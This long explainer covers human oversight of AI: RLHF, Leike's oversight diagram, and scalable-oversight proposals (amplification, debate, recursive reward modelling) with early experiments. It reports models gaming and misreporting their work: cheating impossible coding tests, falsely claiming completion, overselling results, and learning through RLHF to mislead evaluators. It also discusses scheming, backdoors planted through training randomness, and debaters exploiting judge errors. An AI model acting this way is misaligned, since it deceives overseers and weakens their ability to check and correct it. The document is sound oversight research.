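# How human oversight of AI shifts as tasks get harder, and which tasks still give people influence over models

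## What models can do and what people can check

Human oversight of AI means people judging what a model does in a way that can change its training, use or release. Contractors rate a model's answers during training, programmers read the code it writes, and managers decide whether a new version is fit for the public. They all need to tell good work from bad, which has become much harder. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues sorted customers' requests to OpenAI's models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and nearly half were for a piece of writing. One of their sample prompts is for a short story about a bear who makes friends with a seal, and anyone who can read can judge the result. In October 2026 OpenAI published a model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which computer scientists had built many other results. Two days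 later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow treated the hypothesis as false in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), though he had not verified the proof himself. The proof came with a computer-checked version, and other researchers had already posted simpler proofs.

### How people's judgements get into a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the recipe in three steps, and InstructGPT, the system that Ouyang and colleagues built from the language model GPT-3, shows what each step takes from people. OpenAI picked 40 contractors by a screening test. The contractors began by writing good answers by hand, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all. Next the model produced several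 answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked the answers, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they match people's choices as well as possible under the formula

$$P(\text{a person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

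Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. In the last step, which involved no contractors, the model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the model to score higher.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained with RLHF, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and training on verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a unit test computes the reward.

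A reward model also learns the contractors' consistent errors. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes people would find. The hope is that the system learns to avoid mistakes in general, but the ratings are equally consistent with it learning to avoid only the ones people would find.

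Experiments suggest that RLHF can make a model's answers harder for people to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how often human evaluators misjudged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. On question answering, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. Evaluators also approved of the answers more after RLHF, though the answers were not necessarily more correct.

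People also affect a model at two later points. After training, someone has to decide whether to accept its work, as when a programmer merges the model's code into a project or sends it back. And before customers can use a model, the developer has to decide to release it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how that decision could work for advanced systems. Researchers would combine their evidence about the next model into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer would deploy the model. A bad release reaches every user, whereas a bad patch spoils one program and a bad rating is one among tens of thousands.

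A person at one of these points has meaningful influence only if they have a good chance of noticing a serious error and if noticing it changes what happens. A board that reads a safety assessment with a well-hidden flaw can stop the launch but sees no reason to. A rater may see that two answers are both wrong but have no way to report it, because the form offers only "A is better" and "B is better."

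### Leike's diagram

Leike (2023) plotted the difficulty of tasks against AI progress in a February talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same, because a better model doesn't make people better at checking its work. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the rising line crosses the flat one. The graph became standard in the field. When Leike (2024) returned to the subject in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, everyone in the audience had already seen it, and Leike skipped the explanation.

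Opinions on when models' abilities overtake people's ability to check their work have shifted as the models have changed. In the 2023 interview, Leike thought people could mostly judge ChatGPT's answers because its tasks weren't very complex. In July 2024, Leike thought hired raters could still usually tell whether a response was good. By January 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could still read and understand what models produced. Much of their daily work relied on this, including making training data and reading transcripts. These are an insider's impressions of typical output, and they are somewhat at odds with the 2024 experiment, in which evaluators misjudged nearly a third of the programming answers even before RLHF.

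The flat line represents people working alone, and help can raise it. The oversight frontier consists of the hardest tasks on which people can still reliably judge a model's output, with whatever help they have. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising models on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided, usually with help from AI. In Leike's example, one language model writes an entire codebase and another points out possible bugs, which a person then confirms or dismisses.

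The diagram doesn't show that tasks can be hard in different ways. Everyone watching a chess game can see who won, even though few understand a grandmaster's strategy. But Leike remarked in the same talk that it isn't clear anybody has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. So the line that is flat over time sits at very different heights for different tasks.

### Evaluating is easier than producing

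Leike's hope of raising the line depends on the principle that, for most tasks, evaluating work is easier than producing it. The textbook illustration is from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, although nobody has proved it. One problem in NP is 3-SAT, which starts with a formula made of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. With 50 variables, checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the formula, but finding one that works by brute force could take $2^{50}$ attempts, or about a quadrillion.

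The October 2026 result narrows this gap only in theory. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of order $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which grows more slowly than *n*. Fortnow points out that this brings nothing new for some other NP problems, such as Travelling Salesman. It doesn't help with actual formulas either, because the algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

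In the NP example, a satisfying choice of values proves that a formula has a solution, but nobody knows of a proof that is always that short for formulas without one. Software is similar. A reviewer can confirm a bug in minutes if told which input to run and which line to look at, but no single input or line can show that a program has no bugs. Leike acknowledged in the talk that a person can verify each bug an AI assistant reports and still not learn of all the bugs in the program.

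The talk also touched on several outright exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member objected that digital signatures work the other way round, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anybody can verify them. Leike's December 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* adds the example of nutritional supplements. Buyers would need a laboratory to know what is in the bottle, so the market fills up with products that don't contain what the label claims.

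The same essay illustrates the principle with figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. If each had accepted papers at random at the conference's rate of roughly a quarter, they would have agreed on about 62%. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, because two committees can share a blind spot. Still, 12 hours of reading evidently recovers some of what went into 1,000 hours of work.

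Leike adds two caveats to this principle. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. It is also unclear how much easier evaluating work remains than producing it when the reviewer gets no feedback from the real world, for instance because the code may be dangerous to run. People also dispute whether the principle covers AI safety research. One objection, in a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, is that selecting work for its appeal to a reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer.

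### Why checking fails

Some work is too difficult for the person checking it. Leike gives the hypothetical example of a malicious AI system that writes training code. Someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the code no matter how long they study it. The reviewer needs either to know about the trick or to have an assistant that points to the right line.

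Other work is hard to check only because there is so much of it. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, listed this as a separate problem from difficulty, saying there may not be enough people to review the outputs properly. Bowkis and colleagues add that a large volume of work pressures reviewers to hurry, so they miss more in each item. The volume is growing at Anthropic, where researchers in Leike's field wrote most of their code by hand at the start of 2025 and Claude wrote almost all of it a year later.

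The results of some work become clear only much later. Scientists have faked research and gone undetected by their colleagues for decades. Honest mistakes can last as long. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carried light waves, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this case with decisions about releasing AI models. In physics, later experiments corrected the mistake and the delay did little harm. For a safety assessment, the corresponding experiment is to deploy the model and see whether it misbehaves, but by then the developer has already made the decision that the assessment was supposed to inform.

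Finally, people may have no agreed standard to check against, for example when judging which of two answers is less offensive. Leike reports that raters agreed with each other only 70 to 80% of the time on OpenAI's tasks, which were mostly simple requests. Where raters disagree because they want different things, smarter reviewers or more time would do little to resolve the disagreement.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

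A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts agree on. Bowkis and colleagues cite proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment as examples. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and work that looks crisp often involves fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous log.

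A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People can easily see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is difficult to write down a rule for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group. They think models already do it well because people can give a reliable training signal for it, even if they can't say what makes a paragraph good.

A task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically wrong, not merely uncertain. RLHF on such a task pushes the model towards the error. A developer can compensate for uncertain raters by hiring more of them, but when raters are systematically wrong, adding more makes the majority less accurate. If each of eleven raters independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If the output looks better than it is, so that each rater has only a 40% chance, the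 majority is right about 25% of the time. The evaluators in the 2024 experiment, who misjudged 58.5% of the answers, were on average close to the second case.

Bowkis and colleagues apply the term to fuzzy tasks, where they expect most of the danger. But it can also apply to crisp tasks. Whether a program contains a backdoor is a clear question, but reviewers may still consistently answer it wrongly. Researchers have so far had the least success with tasks that are both hard and fuzzy. Leike wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic had made little progress on them, even though it spent a good part of its scalable oversight research on them in 2025.

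### The same reviewer, from ten lines to a month of work

Software shows how checking changes as the task grows, because the reviewer's job nominally stays the same. A reviewer can read every line of a ten-line function that reports whether a given year is a leap year, and can try the awkward cases (1900 was not a leap year, 2000 was). If anything looks odd, they can write their own version in five minutes and compare. They can establish practically everything worth knowing about the function, including that it does nothing beyond the request.

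A reviewer can still read all of a 500-line change, such as one that adds a payment method to an online shop, but reading each line no longer settles whether the lines work together. Ten lines form 45 pairs, and 500 lines form 124,750. Most of those pairs are unrelated, and the reviewer has to guess which ones matter. They can check that the change does roughly what its description promises and that it passes the tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. They can also judge whether it fits the rest of the project, though that judgement is already fuzzy. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats people's own assessment as a gold standard for tasks of this sort, for instance by asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge the change. A maintainer's approval is good evidence of quality, but the maintainer could easily miss a fault that appears only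 when two customers pay at the same instant.

Reading a whole codebase is impractical. A reviewer who managed 300 lines an hour would need more than eight working weeks for 100,000 lines. They can instead run the program and watch it, study a sample of files closely, and confirm or dismiss any particular bug that a colleague or another model reports, but none of this establishes that the rest of the code is sound. The program must also be safe to run. A reviewer who suspects hidden malicious code has to read first, and Leike thinks that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. Rice's theorem also rules out any procedure that can decide, for every possible program, whether it has some given property of behaviour.

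The tests also become less trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures from spring 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The researchers say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect that to change as tasks get harder to verify.

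As a last example, suppose a model spends a month testing whether a new training method makes other models more honest, then hands over the code, the logs and a paper. A reviewer can rerun one of the experiments, check the figures against the logs, and check the statistics. But they will struggle to find out which failed experiments the paper leaves out, or whether the honesty test measures honesty. All four reasons for failure apply here: the analysis may be too hard for the reviewer, the logs are far too long to read, the real proof would come only after release, and experts disagree about what would count as success.

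A reviewer in that position relies on the model's own summary, which is risky. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement. Leike is more hopeful, arguing that researchers can read and understand alignment research done by a human-level model because it is in their own field. That may well be true of each page of the paper, but it is less reassuring about the month of work as a whole, because the reviewer can vouch for the experiments they reran but has to take most of the others on trust.

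## 2016 to 2018: three plans for judging work beyond one person's ability

In 2016, researchers who wrote about supervising AI worried mostly that people would not have enough time to do it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called this problem scalable oversight and illustrated it with a robot that cleans an office. The developers want a result that would satisfy a user who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that take less time to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns only from visible dirt can do well by hiding the mess under a rug, and it may throw out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers.

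Amodei and colleagues mainly proposed getting more out of the little attention that people can spare. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of training episodes, though its performance in all of them counts. It has to learn which easily observed signals predict the reward, and when they stop doing so. The robot might learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that visible dirt usually predicts the user's answer. As a first experiment, they suggested giving an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes while it learns to balance a pole on a cart, and checking whether it learns nearly as fast as it does with a reward in every episode. They also considered asking people for rough rules or overall statistics instead of individual ratings, and using a hierarchy in which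 a top-level agent receives the rare human reward and assigns jobs to agents below it, which it rewards more often.

These ideas assume that someone could judge the robot's work correctly in a few hours. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned to tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person understands well enough to judge. People could wait and see how the economy does, but a model that gets its feedback years later learns very slowly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, a problem we can't solve just by spending more hours on each judgment.

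In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three plans for judging work beyond one person's ability: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. Bowkis and colleagues still name all three as candidates for training models on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such a method in production.

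The plans are easiest to compare on a single question. Suppose an online shop runs on 100,000 lines of code, and its owner wants to know whether the code contains a serious bug. It does contain one, which involves two functions in different files. The first checks that an item is in stock, and the second takes the payment and lowers the stock count. If two customers order the last item at the same instant, both orders pass the check and both customers pay. Each function does its job correctly, so a reviewer could spend two months reading the whole program and still miss the problem.

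### Amplification: a person and many copies of the model

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the model, and the model then learns to give the same answer by itself. Christiano and colleagues run four processes side by side:

1. A person receives a question, puts a series of sub-questions to the model, and writes an answer based on the replies. The system records every choice the person makes.
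2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the replies.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and, together with the main model, answers many more questions.
4. The main model trains on those questions and answers, so that it learns to reach in one step what the team reached in several.

At first the main model's replies are nonsense, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use it for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers in turn. Throughout this process, the person and model together can answer slightly harder questions than the model can alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the process as two repeated steps: amplification, in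 which a person answers a question with access to a model, and training, in which the model imitates the result.

The person who gets the question about the shop answers it without reading the code. They ask whether the part that handles customer accounts contains a serious bug, ask the same about the catalogue and the payments, and then perhaps ask whether any of these parts interfere with each other. If one reply describes customers paying for an item that has run out, they answer yes. If no reply reports a serious bug, they answer no. At another point in training, a person gets the narrower question about payments and splits it by file. Someone else gets a question about ten lines, and this is the only level at which a person reads code. If every question splits into ten, four splits reduce 100,000 lines to ten.

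Each round of training splits a task only once, and the current model answers the pieces as well as it can, so nobody has to work through all four levels for one codebase. People make only small decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers. These decisions are also how the model learns what people want, because there is no outside measure of a good answer. In another example from the paper, a person compares two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of the model estimate the costs, look for risks and work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly, and the person decides how much each of these matters.

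The shop's bug shows how the method can go wrong. Someone who asks about one file at a time gets a truthful "no" for each file and concludes that the shop's code is sound. They can't ask about every combination either, since 10,000 ten-line pieces form about 50 million pairs. They have to think to ask which code reads the stock count and which code changes it. An experienced programmer probably would, but the imitator will learn to ask such questions only if people asked them often enough in its training examples.

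Errors can also pile up. If a verdict of "no serious bug" depends on 100 replies, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only 37% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their experiments. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on the simpler questions one level down.

Those experiments used five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after, say, 20 shuffles. The program splits this into finding where the item is after 10 shuffles and then finding where an item starting from there ends up after 10 more. Across the five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The program had to demonstrate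 its splits only 6,000 to 24,000 times, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So a model can learn from a team that includes itself without the errors growing out of control, which was a real worry. But the program already knew how to split each problem, so the experiments provide no evidence that people can split real ones, as the researchers acknowledge.

Amplification works only if a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than a single copy. The division of labour can be very wasteful. Christiano and colleagues say that ten copies together need only do, for example, 10% better than one, because even a small improvement gives the model something to learn from. The finished model may also solve the problem completely differently from the coordinated copies, since it is trained only on their answers and not on how they divided the work.

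Chess may be a task that lacks this property. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a large crowd of amateurs, coordinated by grandmasters, in an online game. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, offers the game as a possible counterexample, in which one player's better instincts outweighed any number of weaker players. The game is an imperfect test, because a crowd choosing a move together is different from a person splitting a position into questions. But it is hard to say what questions would have helped. A strong player often sees that a position is bad before being able to say why, and amateurs who each study one corner of the board won't reach that judgement by combining what they find. The summary also objects that some tasks consist of steps that have to happen in order. This seems weaker, because the copies in Christiano and colleagues' scheme can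 work one after another, each starting where the last one finished.

Researchers tested task splitting with people in the following years, but the results were inconclusive. According to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, little safety research was still pursuing direct task decomposition by early 2024, because it is so hard to break every problem into simple parts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks can be usefully split as an open question.

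### Debate: an opponent looks for the flaw

In amplification, a person has to come up with the right questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) leaves that to a second AI system that has an incentive to find them. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides who won. The judge could be told to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, and both are trained to win as often as possible. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

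The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge might feel certain after each of these statements and be wrong, so the debate ends only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither side may switch to a better answer. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for a destination includes every possible argument and counterargument, but the judge follows only one line of argument, and two strong debaters will choose the one that decides the question.

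Suppose Alice and Bob debate the shop's code. Alice says it has no serious bug, and Bob says two customers can both pay for the last item. Alice answers that the code checks the stock before every payment. Bob points to the line that checks the stock and the line that lowers the count, and says a second order can pass the check between those two steps. Alice replies that the database locks the item while it processes an order. Bob then reveals the line that releases the lock, which runs before the line that lowers the count.

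The judge has read half a dozen sentences and three lines of code. They only have to decide whether the lock ends too early, which most programmers could do in a minute. The debaters can't misquote the program, because the system shows the judge the actual lines. Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if what the debaters reveal is genuine.

The judge is in a weaker position if Alice is right and the shop has no serious bug. Bob may agree with her, since the rules allow both sides to give the same answer, or he may invent a bug that Alice then refutes. Either way, the judge has seen almost none of the 100,000 lines and can trust the rest only because Bob had every incentive to find a bug and didn't. The verdict therefore depends on how well Bob searched. If a bug is too subtle for both debaters to find, they agree on the wrong answer and the judge has no way of knowing.

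Debate can also be shorter than amplification. If people can reliably compare two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best of a thousand in two statements. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. A person using amplification would have to build the answer from comparisons, which takes about ten levels.

All this depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false answer must contain a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can recognise. A simple case where this fails is a debate over whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody can show the coin, because nothing the debaters say can reveal which of them is lying.

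Forecasts that depend on chance are a more practical case. Suppose Alice uses a weather simulation to argue that a storm will hit a city, and the simulation adds a small random gust at every step. She can choose gusts that are each plausible but together push the storm in a direction it would almost never take. Bob can't point to a wrong step because no single step is wrong. He may be able to show that the gusts don't cancel out as random ones should, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists.

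Arguments can also depend on too many details at once. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it. Alice says that exactly 50 do. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the claim, so an opponent who doesn't know which one is bad has to check them all. "This codebase has no serious bug" is the same type of claim, because one bad line could make it false.

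In 2018, language models weren't good enough to hold a real debate, and the paper's only machine experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge picked the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The liar had to commit to one digit at the start. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the six-pixel figure fell to 74.4%. The experiment showed that an honest player can have an advantage even when both sides choose what the judge sees. It didn't test persuasion, because the players' only evidence was pixels from the image, which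 can't be false or flattering.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised form of debate. They replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Without any debaters, $H$ can answer the questions in P. If a model proposes an answer $x$ and $H$ only has to check it, the range grows to NP. A second model that may raise an objection $y$ extends it again, to questions of the form

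$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, there is an answer that survives every possible objection. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that each of these problems has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

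Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. The rules make her divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half, and Bob again picks a false count. After ten rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 721 is prime, and the judge finds that 721 is 7 × 103. The judge has only had to add pairs of numbers and test one number for primality. A thousand rounds would be enough for all the numbers below $2^{1000}$.

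In theory, the judge can get by with even less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if one all-powerful debater writes out a computation with about a million logic gates and the other points to an error, the judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits.

Optimal play is a very demanding condition. To defend the truth about the primes below $2^{1000}$, Alice needs the exact count, and Bob needs to know which half of a false count is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly $2^{500}$ steps. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a liar may go uncaught because the honest debater can't find the error. The researchers concede that no practical system can play optimally and that what matters is how debaters behave when they play almost optimally.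 They hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't try to mislead, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed part of this assumption. In its version of debate, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, but the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. The method could work for a very long legal contract, but not for a conclusion the model can't support with an argument people could follow. Later theory has further widened the range of problems debate can handle, under conditions of its own.

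Brown-Cohen and colleagues also explain why it takes two debaters. A well-known theorem from the early 1990s shows that a single untrusted but all-powerful machine can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer in PSPACE. But the theorem applies only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. It no longer holds when the computation has to consult a black box, meaning a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can write down, and the researchers model human judgement as a black box. Two competing debaters avoid this problem because the liar's opponent can direct the judge to the one step where a human opinion is needed.

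The other large assumption is that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake. The theorem even lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, for example one that can add and recognise primes, but nobody can choose how people reason. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right, and they expect good debaters to use it. Their suggested remedies include majority votes, training for judges, and giving more weight to people who judge well.

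A judge's mistakes matter more when debaters play optimally. A judge who is wrong about 1% of statements may be wrong in far more than 1% of debates, because the debaters decide which statements the judge rules on, and a debater with a losing case will look for the ones the judge gets wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes this as the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players, for instance with word limits. The PSPACE theorem is therefore best read as describing what debate could achieve if people were reliable on every small point and models could find every flaw. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only".

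### Recursive reward modelling: helpers for the person giving the score

The third plan stays closest to RLHF. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose first training an agent on a task that people can judge unaided, using a reward model learned from human scores. That agent then helps people score a second agent's work on a harder task, the second agent helps them score a third agent's work, and so on. At every stage, people judge the results and the agent works out how to achieve them. In amplification, by comparison, the model learns from how a person breaks down a problem. Leike and colleagues think that imitating human reasoning might produce systems that are easier to understand and trust, but might not be economically competitive.

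One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to produce a single score takes a very long time, so helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the book, and most educated people could tell whether a helper had done it properly. The paper also compares the scheme to a company in which each manager, up to the chief executive, assesses only the people who report to them, with help from other teams.

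For the shop, people would first train helpers on smaller jobs. One helper would find inputs that make a single function fail, which a person can check by running the function. Another would list every place where a program reads or changes a given value, and a third would write tests. With these helpers, people would then start to train an agent that reviews whole codebases.

Suppose this agent reports that two customers can pay for the same item. The person scoring the report reads it along with a helper's list of the lines of code that read or change the stock count, and the result of a test in which two simultaneous orders led to two charges for one item. Their score then helps train the reward model. Unlike someone using amplification, they don't have to find the bug or even think of looking for it.

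A report of no bugs is much harder to score. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating is easier than producing, but they name yes-or-no questions as an exception. If the agent's whole output is "no", the only way to score it is to answer the question oneself. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to write. That works well for "yes, and here is the bug". But an explanation for "no" has to address everything that could go wrong in 100,000 lines of code, so the person will need a lot of help to evaluate it, and the help has to cover all of those possibilities.

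Leike and colleagues accept that the split has to be exhaustive. If no helper checks what happens when two orders arrive together, the score doesn't depend on timing, and the agent can learn to write convincing reports that ignore it. They suggest having one agent propose a list of things to evaluate and another criticise the list for what it leaves out. This might well catch a familiar omission such as timing, but it is less likely to catch a type of problem that neither agent has learned to recognise.

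The paper doesn't settle whether errors grow from one stage to the next. If a helper overlooks timing bugs, people give high scores to a reviewer that overlooks them too, and that reviewer may then help score the next agent. The researchers compare a successful chain to a proof by induction: the first agent is sound and every sound agent produces another, so all of them are sound. This argument works only if there is some limit on how far errors can build up. The researchers suggest using several helpers at once, or training agents to look for each other's mistakes, but don't show that either is enough.

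People also contribute less to the evaluation as the chain gets longer. Once users trust the automated systems, they fill in fewer of the details themselves and rely on those systems for the rest. This saves human effort, but it also makes a mistake in an early helper harder for anyone to notice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that all methods of this kind ultimately depend on a human whose judgement can fail. In this plan, that person is whoever scored the first helpers, perhaps several generations of agents earlier.

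Recursive reward modelling needs tasks whose evaluation breaks down into easier evaluations, the easiest of which people can do alone. Leike and colleagues mention introducing a new gene into an ecosystem as a task people can't judge directly, because the effects take so long to appear. Their method may not be able to handle this task either. Helpers could summarise laboratory results or check the statistics, and people could score that work. But the project's owner wants to know what the gene will do to other species in 30 years, and a helper's prediction of this is no easier to score than the original plan, because people would have to release the gene and wait to see whether the prediction was right.

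## 2019 to 2022: the first experiments with human judges

All three 2018 plans work only if people judge small pieces of a large task correctly and those judgements add up to a correct verdict on the whole. The first experiments avoided both conditions by using programs and neural networks as judges. From 2019, researchers used people instead.

### Splitting a task into parts

Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, tested whether a group can judge an argument when each member sees only one step of it. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An "expert" who had read the whole review wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw the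 quotations for one sub-claim and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others assumed the sub-claims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. With full arguments, the group accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so its verdicts were right 69% of the time. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the data. With the cut-off tuned in the same way, judges who saw the claim but no argument were right 55% of the time, a difference of about seven claims in 49. The group with full arguments was also right 55% of the time under a stricter cut-off, which required the median judge to be at least 75% sure of every step.

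At one intermediate cut-off, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges hadn't noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument linked the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that the link was missing. The judges also tended to believe the claims, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

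*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used splitting to train a model. A program cut a novel into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised those summaries in batches, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. At every level, contractors wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two attempts by the model, as in ordinary RLHF. They read only the text the model was given, either a passage or a batch of lower-level summaries. Having them read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

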